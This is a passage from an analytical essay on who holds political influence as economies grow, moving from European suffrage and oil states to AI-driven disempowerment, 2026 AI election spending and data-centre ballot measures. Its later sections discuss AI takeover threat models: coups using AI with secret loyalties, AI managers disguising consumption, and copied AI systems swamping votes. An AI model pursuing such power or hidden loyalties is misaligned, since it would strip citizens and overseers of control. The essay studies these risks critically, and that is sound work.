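In the model, if the poor could threaten a revolution in three years out of five, temporary transfers would be worth 13.2 to them, more than a revolution. The elite could then stay in charge by paying whenever it had to. A well-organised working class may therefore get money instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Bismarck's government gave workers social insurance while a Prussian oligarchy kept real control. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers. German workers became more secure but gained little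 influence until 1918 and 1919, when defeat in war brought the old order close to revolution.

South Korea and Taiwan are similar cases. Both governments feared communist revolts and redistributed farmland early, about half of it in South Korea and a quarter in Taiwan. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that because the gains from growth were then widely shared, there was less unrest and democracy came much later. A modernisation theorist would point out that both countries did become democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, after decades of rapid growth.

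Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have since posted a correction to the paper, and one step in the original is indeed wrong. That step compares a revolution with a future in which the elite only ever offers transfers. But poor people who expect to win the vote at the next opportunity may reasonably accept a transfer now. In the example, they would do so if opportunities came in about 7 to 44 percent of years, and the model then no longer predicts reform with certainty. If opportunities are rarer, such as one year in twenty, the original result holds.

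Two assumptions matter more for the argument about shares. The first is that nobody can take the vote away. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then removed 2.8 million of them from the rolls in 1850, and Italy and Germany became dictatorships between the world wars. The second is that poor voters get the taxes they want. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality after taxes, and that inequality can rise after democratisation, so winning the vote may bring less effective power than the model assumes.

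### Fear of revolution in Europe

British politicians were open about their motives for extending the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1831 and 1832, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots had broken out across the country in the years before. In the 1850s the House of Commons rejected several reform proposals because it saw no need for them, but it passed one in 1867, after an economic downturn and a riot in Hyde Park.

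Acemoglu and Robinson doubt some historians' view that party rivalry explains the 1867 reform better. On that view, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives might have hoped that new voters would be grateful. But the reform added 145 percent to the electorate in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strong, and the party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women, who won the vote in Britain in 1918 and 1928. They attribute this mainly to changing social values, because the suffragettes never seriously threatened revolution. So a group can gain formal power without much leverage of this kind, at least when those in charge do not expect to lose much by it.

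Examples like these are easy to pick selectively, but Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory systematically on 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938. An elite's fear can't be observed directly, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. News of a revolution in Paris could alarm the Danish king and encourage his opponents, even though nothing in Denmark had caused it.

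One additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major reform in that year by 75 percent. Nearby revolutions had a larger effect than distant ones. Income, education and urbanisation mostly had no significant effect, although income helped predict when reforms happened.

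The main weakness of this test is that European revolutions came in a few waves, in 1820, 1830, 1848 and around the end of the First World War. Anything else that spread across the continent in those years, such as new political ideas, could produce the same pattern. Aidt and Jensen checked this by comparing countries within the same year, which removes whatever affected them all equally. The effect remained, though it was estimated less precisely. The result also barely changed when they left out everything after 1913, so the Russian Revolution does not drive it.

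In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, greater inequality makes reform more likely because transfers are no longer enough to prevent a revolution. Aidt and Jensen also let elites use force, and an elite is willing to spend more on repression when it has more to lose under democracy. In their data, a revolution abroad had less effect on voting rights in more unequal countries. Their estimates imply that the effect reached zero at a Gini coefficient of about 0.53, well within the range they observed. That figure is rough because the inequality data are sparse, but it suggests that a threat of revolt may fail to win influence for the people who have the least of it.

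Elites also conceded as little as they could. Aidt and Jensen note that elites often widened the vote for the lower chamber while keeping control of an upper chamber that could block its laws. Sweden's Conservatives similarly accepted votes for all men in one chamber but kept extra votes for wealthy taxpayers in the other. They conceded fully only in 1918, amid mass protests and news of revolution in Russia and Germany.

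### Taxes and armies

Even rulers who did not fear revolution needed money and soldiers. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that Europe's constant wars forced rulers to bargain with their people for both. People hid their goods, dodged recruiters and rebelled against new taxes, so rulers offered them legal rights, a parliament to approve taxes, and eventually pensions in return. Tilly thought that many newer states had skipped this stage. A government that gets its weapons and money from a foreign ally has less need to bargain with its own people.

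The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied a related bargain in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers 20 countries over two centuries. They found that governments raised taxes on the rich mainly when they fought wars with mass armies, and that extending the vote did much less by itself. Their explanation rests more on fairness than on bargaining strength. When the state conscripts poor men to fight, people find it hard to object to taxing the rich to help fund the war. They trace mass armies to technology. Railways made it possible to move and supply millions of soldiers, and more accurate weapons later made such large armies less useful.

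The evidence that war also widened the vote is mixed. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war added between 3 and 4 percentage points to the share of men who could vote, but that war did not help predict when major reforms happened. Sweden extended the vote even though it stayed out of the First World War. War seems to explain taxes on the rich better than who could vote.

These explanations don't exclude each other, and growth plays a part in all of them. Lipset emphasized higher incomes and more schooling, while the others put more weight on the kind of growth. Factories brought workers together in cities where they could strike and riot, railways carried armies, and wages and trade gave governments something to tax. This growth made ordinary people both more useful and more dangerous to the powerful. At least for Europe before 1938, the evidence that fear of revolt mattered is stronger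 than the evidence that income did, which supports the premise that influence depends on leverage as well as resources. It also means we can learn little from Europe's experience about growth that doesn't depend on workers.

### When the money comes out of the ground

Oil-producing countries offer a way to study that kind of growth. A few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can produce most of a government's income. Political scientists call a government that relies mainly on such income a *rentier state*. It can make its citizens rich without needing much from them.

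Kuwait's merchants are a clear example of a group that grew richer while losing political influence, as Jill Crystal describes in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990). Before oil, the ruling family depended on them for customs duties and loans, and in 1938 they forced the ruler to accept an elected council, though he soon dissolved it. Oil money meant that the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money, and it also let the state make them much richer through contracts and protected markets. In return, they largely gave up their claim to a say in government.

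In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exporters, both in the Middle East and elsewhere, were less democratic than their incomes and other characteristics would predict. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of a say. They can also afford more police and soldiers. And oil makes a country richer without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that modernisation theorists consider important for democracy.

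Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected to comparing oil states with other countries, just as Acemoglu and colleagues had objected to comparing rich countries with poor ones. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a dictatorship even without oil. So they followed individual countries over long periods, some from as far back as 1800. In general, countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic.

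Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over the industry and its profits. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found no harmful effect before the 1970s but a clear one since about 1980. This timing suggests that the harm comes from governments receiving the oil money rather than from the oil itself, which fits the idea that rulers can ignore their citizens when they have another source of income. Treisman likewise treats a few petrostates as exceptions to the rule that development brings democracy.

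The main claim in all of these studies is that oil helps existing autocracies survive. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. This limits what we can learn from the Gulf states, because most of their citizens never had much formal power to lose. Kuwait's merchants did, but they were a small elite.

### Gulf citizens and Norwegians

Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are among the richest people in the world. They pay no income tax, and many have secure government jobs. They are a small minority in their own countries. Migrants, who have almost no prospect of a vote, do most of the work, so a general strike by citizens would do little to stop oil production.

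Their governments still respond to them. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. This looks very much like the temporary transfer in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because Saudis got money but no parliament that could decide future spending.

Kuwait comes closest to an exception. Its 1962 constitution created an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws, and for decades it did both, often to the annoyance of the ruling family. But in May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their benefits but had no obvious way to make him reverse the decision, since the state did not depend on their taxes.

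Norway is also a rich oil producer, and its citizens kept their influence. The most important difference may be that Norway became a democracy before it found oil. It adopted its constitution in 1814, and parliament won control over the government in 1884. All men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. When oil companies made the country's first big offshore discovery in 1969, Norway already had competing parties, strong unions, independent courts and a civil service used to answering to parliament, so no ruler could treat the oil as his own. Elected politicians taxed the oil companies heavily, set up a state company, and later put most of the revenue into a publicly owned fund. Parliament votes every year on how much of the fund to spend.

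The Norwegian case shows that institutions which predate the wealth can govern it. Citizens won those institutions when the state needed their taxes and labour, and a huge new source of income did not undo them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict this, because the vote is valuable for the influence it gives people in years when they have little else to bargain with.

Norwegians kept their bargaining power after oil made the country rich. Most of them still worked outside the oil industry, and they still pay some of the highest taxes in the world. A government that ignored its voters would still have needed nurses, teachers and builders to come to work. Norway's institutions have therefore survived great wealth, but they have not yet been tested in a state that could do without its citizens.

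## How AI-driven growth could shift power to firms, states and AI systems

Norway's government still depends on its nurses, builders and taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. AI could end that dependence, and people could then lose influence bit by bit even if no AI system tried to seize power.

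### Institutions that need people

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also do so without trying. Firms pay the workers they need, and other firms then make what those workers want to buy. A state that needs engineers and taxpayers builds schools. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than elections do, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. If so, voting has seemed more powerful than it is, because states also needed people's work and taxes.

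Older machines also replaced people at weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, but the workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. AI might leave few such tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions towards using AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that relied on human soldiers might fall behind its neighbours. Expectations add to the pressure, because when people think that AI will take over a trade, fewer of them train for it and employers need the machines sooner.

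The paper describes relative and absolute disempowerment in each of three areas.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or benefits, but direct a shrinking part of what the economy does | AI activity outbids people for land, energy and materials until they cannot afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI systems make and select most of what people see | Harmful ideologies spread through AI systems, even if they ruin the people who hold them |
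| State | Crime falls and services improve, while elections change less and less | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat, under laws they cannot understand |

The cultural part draws on evolutionary theory. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a belief could keep spreading even while its human followers fared badly. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the milder outcome with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

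When a good is in fixed supply, a relative loss of income can become an absolute loss of that good. Suppose that citizens' income doubles from 60 to 120 while AI owners' income grows from 40 to 360, as in the contest example, and that both groups spend a tenth of their income on land. If there are 100 acres, citizens' land falls from 60 acres to 25. They can buy twice as many factory goods, but they have less than half the land to live on and grow food. A council that still answered to them could reserve land for housing and farms, so the economic loss becomes dangerous mainly if they have lost political influence too.

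Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from such an economy shifts the burden onto the state. If the government supports everyone out of taxes on AI, it gains leverage over citizens because they depend on it for their income. Citizens also lose leverage over the government, since it no longer depends on their work.

The paper describes a chain of plausible mechanisms but does not measure them. Its claim about states has some support from oil-rich countries, but its claims about the economy and culture have no close precedent. It also leaves open whether the power citizens lose would go to the owners of firms, the people who run states, or AI systems themselves.

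### Labour's share and the owners of capital

Firms would gain political influence in two ways. Income would shift from wages to profits, giving owners more to spend on politics. Production would also need fewer workers, so workers would have less leverage from withholding their labor.

The first step might seem to have begun in the United States, where pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income counts everything the economy earns, including profits and rents. Employees are on track to receive less than half of it in 2026, which would be the first such year since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports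 a record low. Its figure is higher because it covers a different part of the economy and counts some of what self-employed people earn as pay.

Labour's share can fall without pay falling. International Business Times explains that profits grew much faster than pay, with domestic profits before tax up 23.4 percent. The figures also do not establish that AI caused the drop. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes, and the American labour share began its long decline around 2000, well before today's AI. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but not necessarily by replacing workers. If chipmakers earn enormous profits from a data-centre boom, labour's share falls even if every worker keeps the same job at the same wage.

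In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He separates *bottleneck* work, without which growth would stall, from *supplementary* work, which isn't needed for growth. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while performing in a theatre is probably supplementary. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary jobs. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

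Labour's share of income can fall without a pay cut. If people's work is worth 60 and machines produce 40, labour's share is 60 percent. If machines later produce 2,940 and people's work is still worth 60, the share is 2 percent. If those machines can run without people, a general strike would then reduce output by 2 percent. Today it would reduce output by far more than labour's share of income, because most machines need people to run them. So workers could lose leverage even faster than they lose their share of income.

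In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would remove a limit on inequality. When machines need workers, building more machines makes workers scarcer and raises wages, so owners cannot keep getting richer relative to workers forever. That would no longer hold if machines could replace workers. Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty's warning that wealth would concentrate without limit was wrong about the past but would be right about such a future. Families that save more and invest better would own an ever larger share of the economy.

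Other economists have given reasons to doubt that labour's share will fall so far. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that workers can keep a large share of income even if machines do almost every task, as long as the remaining tasks are essential. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, much as rich countries now spend little of their income on food. Restrepo excludes this case by assuming that computers can do every essential task. Matthew Rognlie, replying to Piketty in 2015, found that most of the long-run rise in capital's share came from housing, and argued that returns tend to fall as capital accumulates. Customers may also prefer a human nurse, priest or athlete to a machine that does the job equally well.

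These replies make the size and timing of the change uncertain, and nobody has data from an economy close to full automation. Rising wages would not resolve this uncertainty, because in a simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages climb as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

A shift from wages to profits also matters less if most people own shares, but by the Federal Reserve's estimates, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the stocks that households hold. Many other people have a small stake through a pension fund, but this gives them income rather than control. A teacher whose pension includes shares in an AI company receives part of its profits, while the company's managers decide which politicians it supports.

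### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on American elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

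Two networks spent this money, and they disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national framework that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Some of the industry's spending therefore cancelled out.

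*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. According to Stan, Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat its opponent but did not clearly get a friendlier representative.

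Both networks then became more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Results for the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much, were similar. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. The side backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of them. These groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Crypto's main network still advertised a win rate of about 92 percent. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*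 that the network got this figure by giving money to candidates who were going to win anyway. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

These defeats are evidence against a simple link between money and votes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But donors can gain influence without winning elections. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a senator drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target, donors get what they wanted without any effect on election results. The 2026 losses should reduce that fear. The sums were also small for an industry of this size, so the losses are weak evidence of what ten times as much would buy.

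### Forty-one votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they sided against the data centres in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio towns approved outright bans, and some towns banned only centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power.

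Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the votes against data centers to anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds a wish for local control. Nobody needed these voters as workers, and many of them were presumably richer than their parents. They prevailed because the rules gave them a vote and the companies needed land in their towns. Full automation would not remove this leverage, because an economy without workers would still need land for its computers.

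This power is limited, though, because in James Coleman's terms the towns could stop things but not bring them about. They could refuse a building, but they had no say over what companies do with AI or who receives the profits. A company that one town rejects can also try another. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, and some of the measures in Illinois were only advisory. The 41 places were also not a random sample, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised.

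The votes are still evidence that citizens have not yet lost their influence to the AI industry. They may also affect larger decisions. A poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown, who made the issue central to his Senate campaign, won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

### States that could do without their citizens

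A state gains power over its citizens if it no longer needs their taxes, their work or their obedience. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people produce wealth, and would have much less reason to do so if AI produced it instead. In their account, firms first stop hiring junior staff, then replace more senior people, and governments come to rely on the income from AI.

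Suppose a government raises 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from other sources. If a tenth of its workers strike for a year, it loses 8 percent of its revenue. Now suppose taxes on AI companies bring in another 900 and taxes on wages stay at 80. The same strike costs it 0.8 percent of its revenue. Citizens may get better schools and hospitals from the extra money, but they can no longer do the government much harm by refusing to work.

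The government in this example now depends on AI companies for 90 percent of its income. If those companies can move abroad, or if there are only two or three of them, they have gained the leverage that workers lost. Officials gain it only if they own the AI systems or can tax companies that cannot leave, in which case the state could become more powerful relative to everyone else.

Governments also still need people to administer the law and use force. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials apply the law with some discretion, and that soldiers and police can refuse orders. A government cannot treat people too badly if it recruits its soldiers from their families. Automating administration and weapons would remove these limits. Surveillance could also stop protests before they start, which would weaken the fear of revolt that helped Europeans win the vote.

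Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. Near the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or roughly one for every 57. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) points out that a government could assign a separate AI agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. He also describes a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. China was already authoritarian, so the study does not show that AI makes democracies abandon elections.

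Power could also shift much faster. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group has always needed many helpers to seize a country, and that AI could replace those helpers. A head of state could use AI to build security forces that obey no one else. A company or an official could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover. In each case, a handful of leaders would gain power at the expense of other officials as well as citizens.

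Page also describes how AI could help citizens by greatly reducing the time and expertise needed to check a politician's claims, voting record and expenses. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. In an experiment with about 3,000 participants, people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, but they improved only about as much as people do with an ordinary web search.

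Cheap expertise could nevertheless matter a good deal in the contest model. In the earlier example of two sides with equal votes and hours but unequal money, tenfold growth in money alone cut the poorer side's share of influence from 37 to 17 percent. If AI also made everyone's votes and hours ten times as effective, the share would stay at 37 percent. This requires citizens to have AI that is about as good as their opponents' and that works for them. Page states a similar condition, and relies on competition and openness to stop AI companies from slanting the information they supply.

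### AI systems as advisers, owners and voters

AI systems could themselves gain influence, most easily through delegation. A council might ask an AI system which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. If the council would have accepted different advice just as readily, the system influences the outcome, even though only councillors vote.

Whether citizens lose out when decisions are handed to an AI system depends on whose interests the system serves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people may gain control by handing decisions to AI systems that understand their interests and pursue them competently. A reply defending Kulveit and colleagues' paper argues that if a government's AI served the state as an institution, ministers would end up approving decisions that nobody had really made. If it served the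 president personally, the country would be a dictatorship. A system that served each citizen would avoid both problems, but a government has no obvious reason to build one.

The same reply compares future humans to British kings. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. If that history is a guide, a ruling group notices when it is losing power and fights back, which makes a gradual and peaceful loss less likely. Ordinary citizens may find the loss harder to notice, since they have less power and nobody takes it from them all at once.

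Property would give AI systems more lasting influence. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which could own assets, sign contracts and appear in court. Humans would own the company and receive its profits, but AI managers would decide how to use its computers and money, and could pass limited authority on to other AI systems. According to the article, badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, leaving those whose managers pursue consistent goals. The proposal is meant to make AI systems answerable to the law, but it could still move economic decisions away from people if owners collect their profits and rarely question the managers' decisions.

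*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that AI systems would end up with much wealth of their own. If they earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. A commenter replies that some companies earn more than their costs and grow despite competition. AI systems could also disguise consumption as investment. For example, an AI manager that buys more chips may be serving its owners, itself or both.

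The critique concludes that, unless AI systems are misaligned, power is more likely to become concentrated among a few people than to pass out of human control altogether. This is an important objection to Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that all humans will lose power, but ordinary citizens' share of influence falls in either case. The critique also argues that a gradual process gives people time to notice what is happening and respond. This seems right as long as the people who notice still have enough influence to act.

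Giving AI systems the vote would be the largest change in formal power. No country is close to allowing this, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings among the questions societies may have to settle quickly. If some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, people who believe everyone bound by a law deserves a say will find it hard to deny them the vote.

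In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out the main difficulty, which is that software is easy to copy. If the town with 10,000 voters gave every AI system a vote and the firm ran 90,000 copies of one system, the residents' share of the votes would fall to 10 percent. Power would go to whoever could afford the most computers. The town would also have to decide what counts as one voter. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, which might be counted as one agent or eighteen. Limiting the number of AI votes would help less if all the copies voted alike, since even a bloc of 200 votes could decide many of the town's elections.

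### Whether citizens could copy the winners

Citizens might be able to copy whatever strategies firms, officials and AI systems use to gain influence. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which he examined in 2019, makes this idea precise. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI system with conflicting goals controls 1 percent. The humans then amount to 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system. If every group can do whatever the AI system does, with equal success, then by symmetry each of the hundred players can expect 1 percent of the influence over the future. Humans can therefore expect to keep 99 percent of the influence just by copying the AI system's strategy.

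The argument is about keeping whatever share people start with, so it doesn't help citizens whose share has already shrunk. It also assumes that people hold their resources in a form they can use. A 30-year-old may have $20,000 in savings and expect to earn $2 million over her career. Nearly all her wealth is future work, which she can't sell today to buy shares in AI companies. If AI cuts the value of her work by 90%, she loses most of her wealth before she can invest it. An AI company's owners don't have this problem, because their wealth is already in AI.

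To keep their share of capital, people who do own some would have to match the winners' saving rate as well as their investments. Suppose citizens own 60 percent of all capital and AI owners 40 percent, and both earn 5 percent a year. Citizens live on their investments and reinvest only enough for their capital to grow by 1 percent a year, while the AI owners' capital grows by 4 percent. After 50 years, citizens' capital has grown by about 64 percent, but their share has dropped from 60 to 26 percent. They could have kept their share by spending less, but that is much harder for a family that lives on its dividends than for a billionaire.

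Some opportunities are also closed to small investors. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies while these were private. A stock-market listing removes that barrier, but by then earlier investors have taken much of the gain. Another commenter answered that such rules would hold back most AI systems too. That protects humans as a group against AI systems, but still leaves most citizens unprotected against the few people who can invest early.

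In politics, citizens would also have to organise, which Mancur Olson thought large, scattered groups often fail to do. AI assistants could make this easier by finding people with shared interests and negotiating on their behalf. But this wouldn't answer Wei Dai's objection, since citizens cannot copy a strategy they don't understand.

Copying also fails when the largest group takes everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observes that a minority cannot copy the majority's strategy in a vote. If a vote decides how to use some resource and 10 percent of the voters want something different from the rest, they get nothing, as Ben did with his 49 percent, rather than control of a tenth of it. Where one person has one vote, majority rule favours dispersed citizens over a firm, because the firm cannot turn its money directly into ballots. In the Ohio towns that banned data centres, opponents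 could win by outnumbering the companies' supporters, without matching the companies' spending.

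## Whether a smaller share matters if everyone is richer

Citizens who cannot keep their share of influence might still be content. Most people would probably first question the last step of the argument, that more wealth does not make up for this loss. Someone who never enjoyed politics might gladly let others run the country in return for a doubled income and a cure for cancer.

### Aristocrats who lost power and lived well

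In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, replied that gradual and peaceful disempowerment might be a good thing. He argued that groups often lose relative power when economies grow. His main example was the landed aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution. Few people regret this, since individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and most other people lived better.

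*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a blog post, uses the same history to answer people who expect humans to stay in charge of an AI economy by owning it. Aristocrats were well placed to profit from industrialisation, because they owned most of the land and controlled politics at a time when factories and railways needed enormous investment. But most of the growth came from new kinds of business, which outsiders often started with a small loan and expanded out of profits. The post's guess is that established owners capture less than half of the value in each round of new businesses. Even at half, they would own an eighth of the economy after three rounds.

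On living standards, though, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agrees with Barnett. It is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

That comparison shows that growth can be worth more than power, but not that aristocrats lost nothing else when they lost power. A lord who had kept control of Parliament would still have had antibiotics, and he would have paid lower taxes. Britain's top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949, and the House of Lords lost its veto in between. After 1917, Russian nobles lost their land and sometimes their lives. One commenter on the post remarks that people notice only the royal families that survived industrialisation.

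Aristocrats also started with much more than an equal share of power. A landowner who had once chosen his district's member of Parliament ended up with one vote, like everyone else. Citizens of a democracy start with one vote each, so if they lose influence to the owners of AI, they end up with less than an equal share.

Barnett also welcomes the change because he thinks AI systems may matter morally. Parents let their children grow up and pursue their own goals, and he thinks people might owe the same to AI systems that act peacefully and lawfully. This argument would justify citizens' loss of influence but not reduce it. It also depends on AI systems having interests of their own, and on the influence going to them rather than to a few human owners. Even then, the comparison with children is limited, because a grown child gets only one vote, which isn't enough to outvote her parents on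 everything.

### What the law can promise the weak

Barnett also argued that relative weakness need not be dangerous. Any individual today is far weaker than everyone else combined, who could easily kill her and take what she owns. The law protects her, so she doesn't live in fear of this. Barnett thinks laws could similarly protect people from AI systems that are collectively much stronger than they are. People wouldn't need jobs, because they could live off what they own, as retirees live off savings, investments and public benefits.

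Ian Turner replied that chimpanzees and dolphins could not have used laws to keep humans out of their habitats, and asked why laws would bind a superintelligent AI. He also expected AI systems to manage capital better than people do, and so eventually to own all of it. Unlike chimpanzees and dolphins, people can write the laws and design the AI systems before they become the weaker party. But they may lack the advantages of retirees, who vote and are supported by workers who expect to grow old too.

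In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) draws a distinction that helps explain when Barnett's comparison works. An agent that can interfere with you already has power over you, but one that might merely come into existence does not. Everyone else in the country could in theory combine against you, but they are millions of people with no common plan. The customers in a café already have this power if they are all hostile to you and each knows that the others would support him in throwing you out. So the law can protect a weak individual partly because the people who could overpower her are divided. It would presumably protect people better against many AI systems with rival owners than against a single company whose systems also ran the police.

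Even fairly good protection may not be enough over a lifetime. If there is an independent 2 percent chance each year that somebody powerful takes a person's wealth, her chance of still having it after 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent. If the yearly risk is 0.2 percent, her chance is 90 percent.

Even if growth makes up for the risk of seizure on average, most people may still be ruined. Suppose a citizen's wealth would grow by 5 percent a year if she gave up her political influence, but with a 2 percent risk each year of losing it all. After 50 years she would have a 36 percent chance of having 11.5 times as much and a 64 percent chance of having nothing, for an average of 4.2 times. If she kept her influence, her wealth would grow by only 1 percent a year but would be safe, leaving her with 1.6 times as much for certain. Someone who lives on her wealth has good reason to choose the smaller,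 certain amount. Insurance would not help much, because a government that seized one citizen's wealth might well seize everyone's, including the insurer's.

The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the real risk would vary from year to year. A government that has respected property for decades is probably safer than one that has just taken power. But citizens with little influence could do nothing if the risk rose.

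### Two kinds of liberty

The idea that people might reasonably prefer a secure private life to a share in power is at least two centuries old. In his 1819 lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, Benjamin Constant observed that citizens of the ancient republics made laws, judged officials and decided on war in person. They called this liberty, even though the community controlled their private lives so closely that a Spartan musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. The liberty modern people want is mostly the freedom to speak, work, worship, travel and use their property without arbitrary interference.

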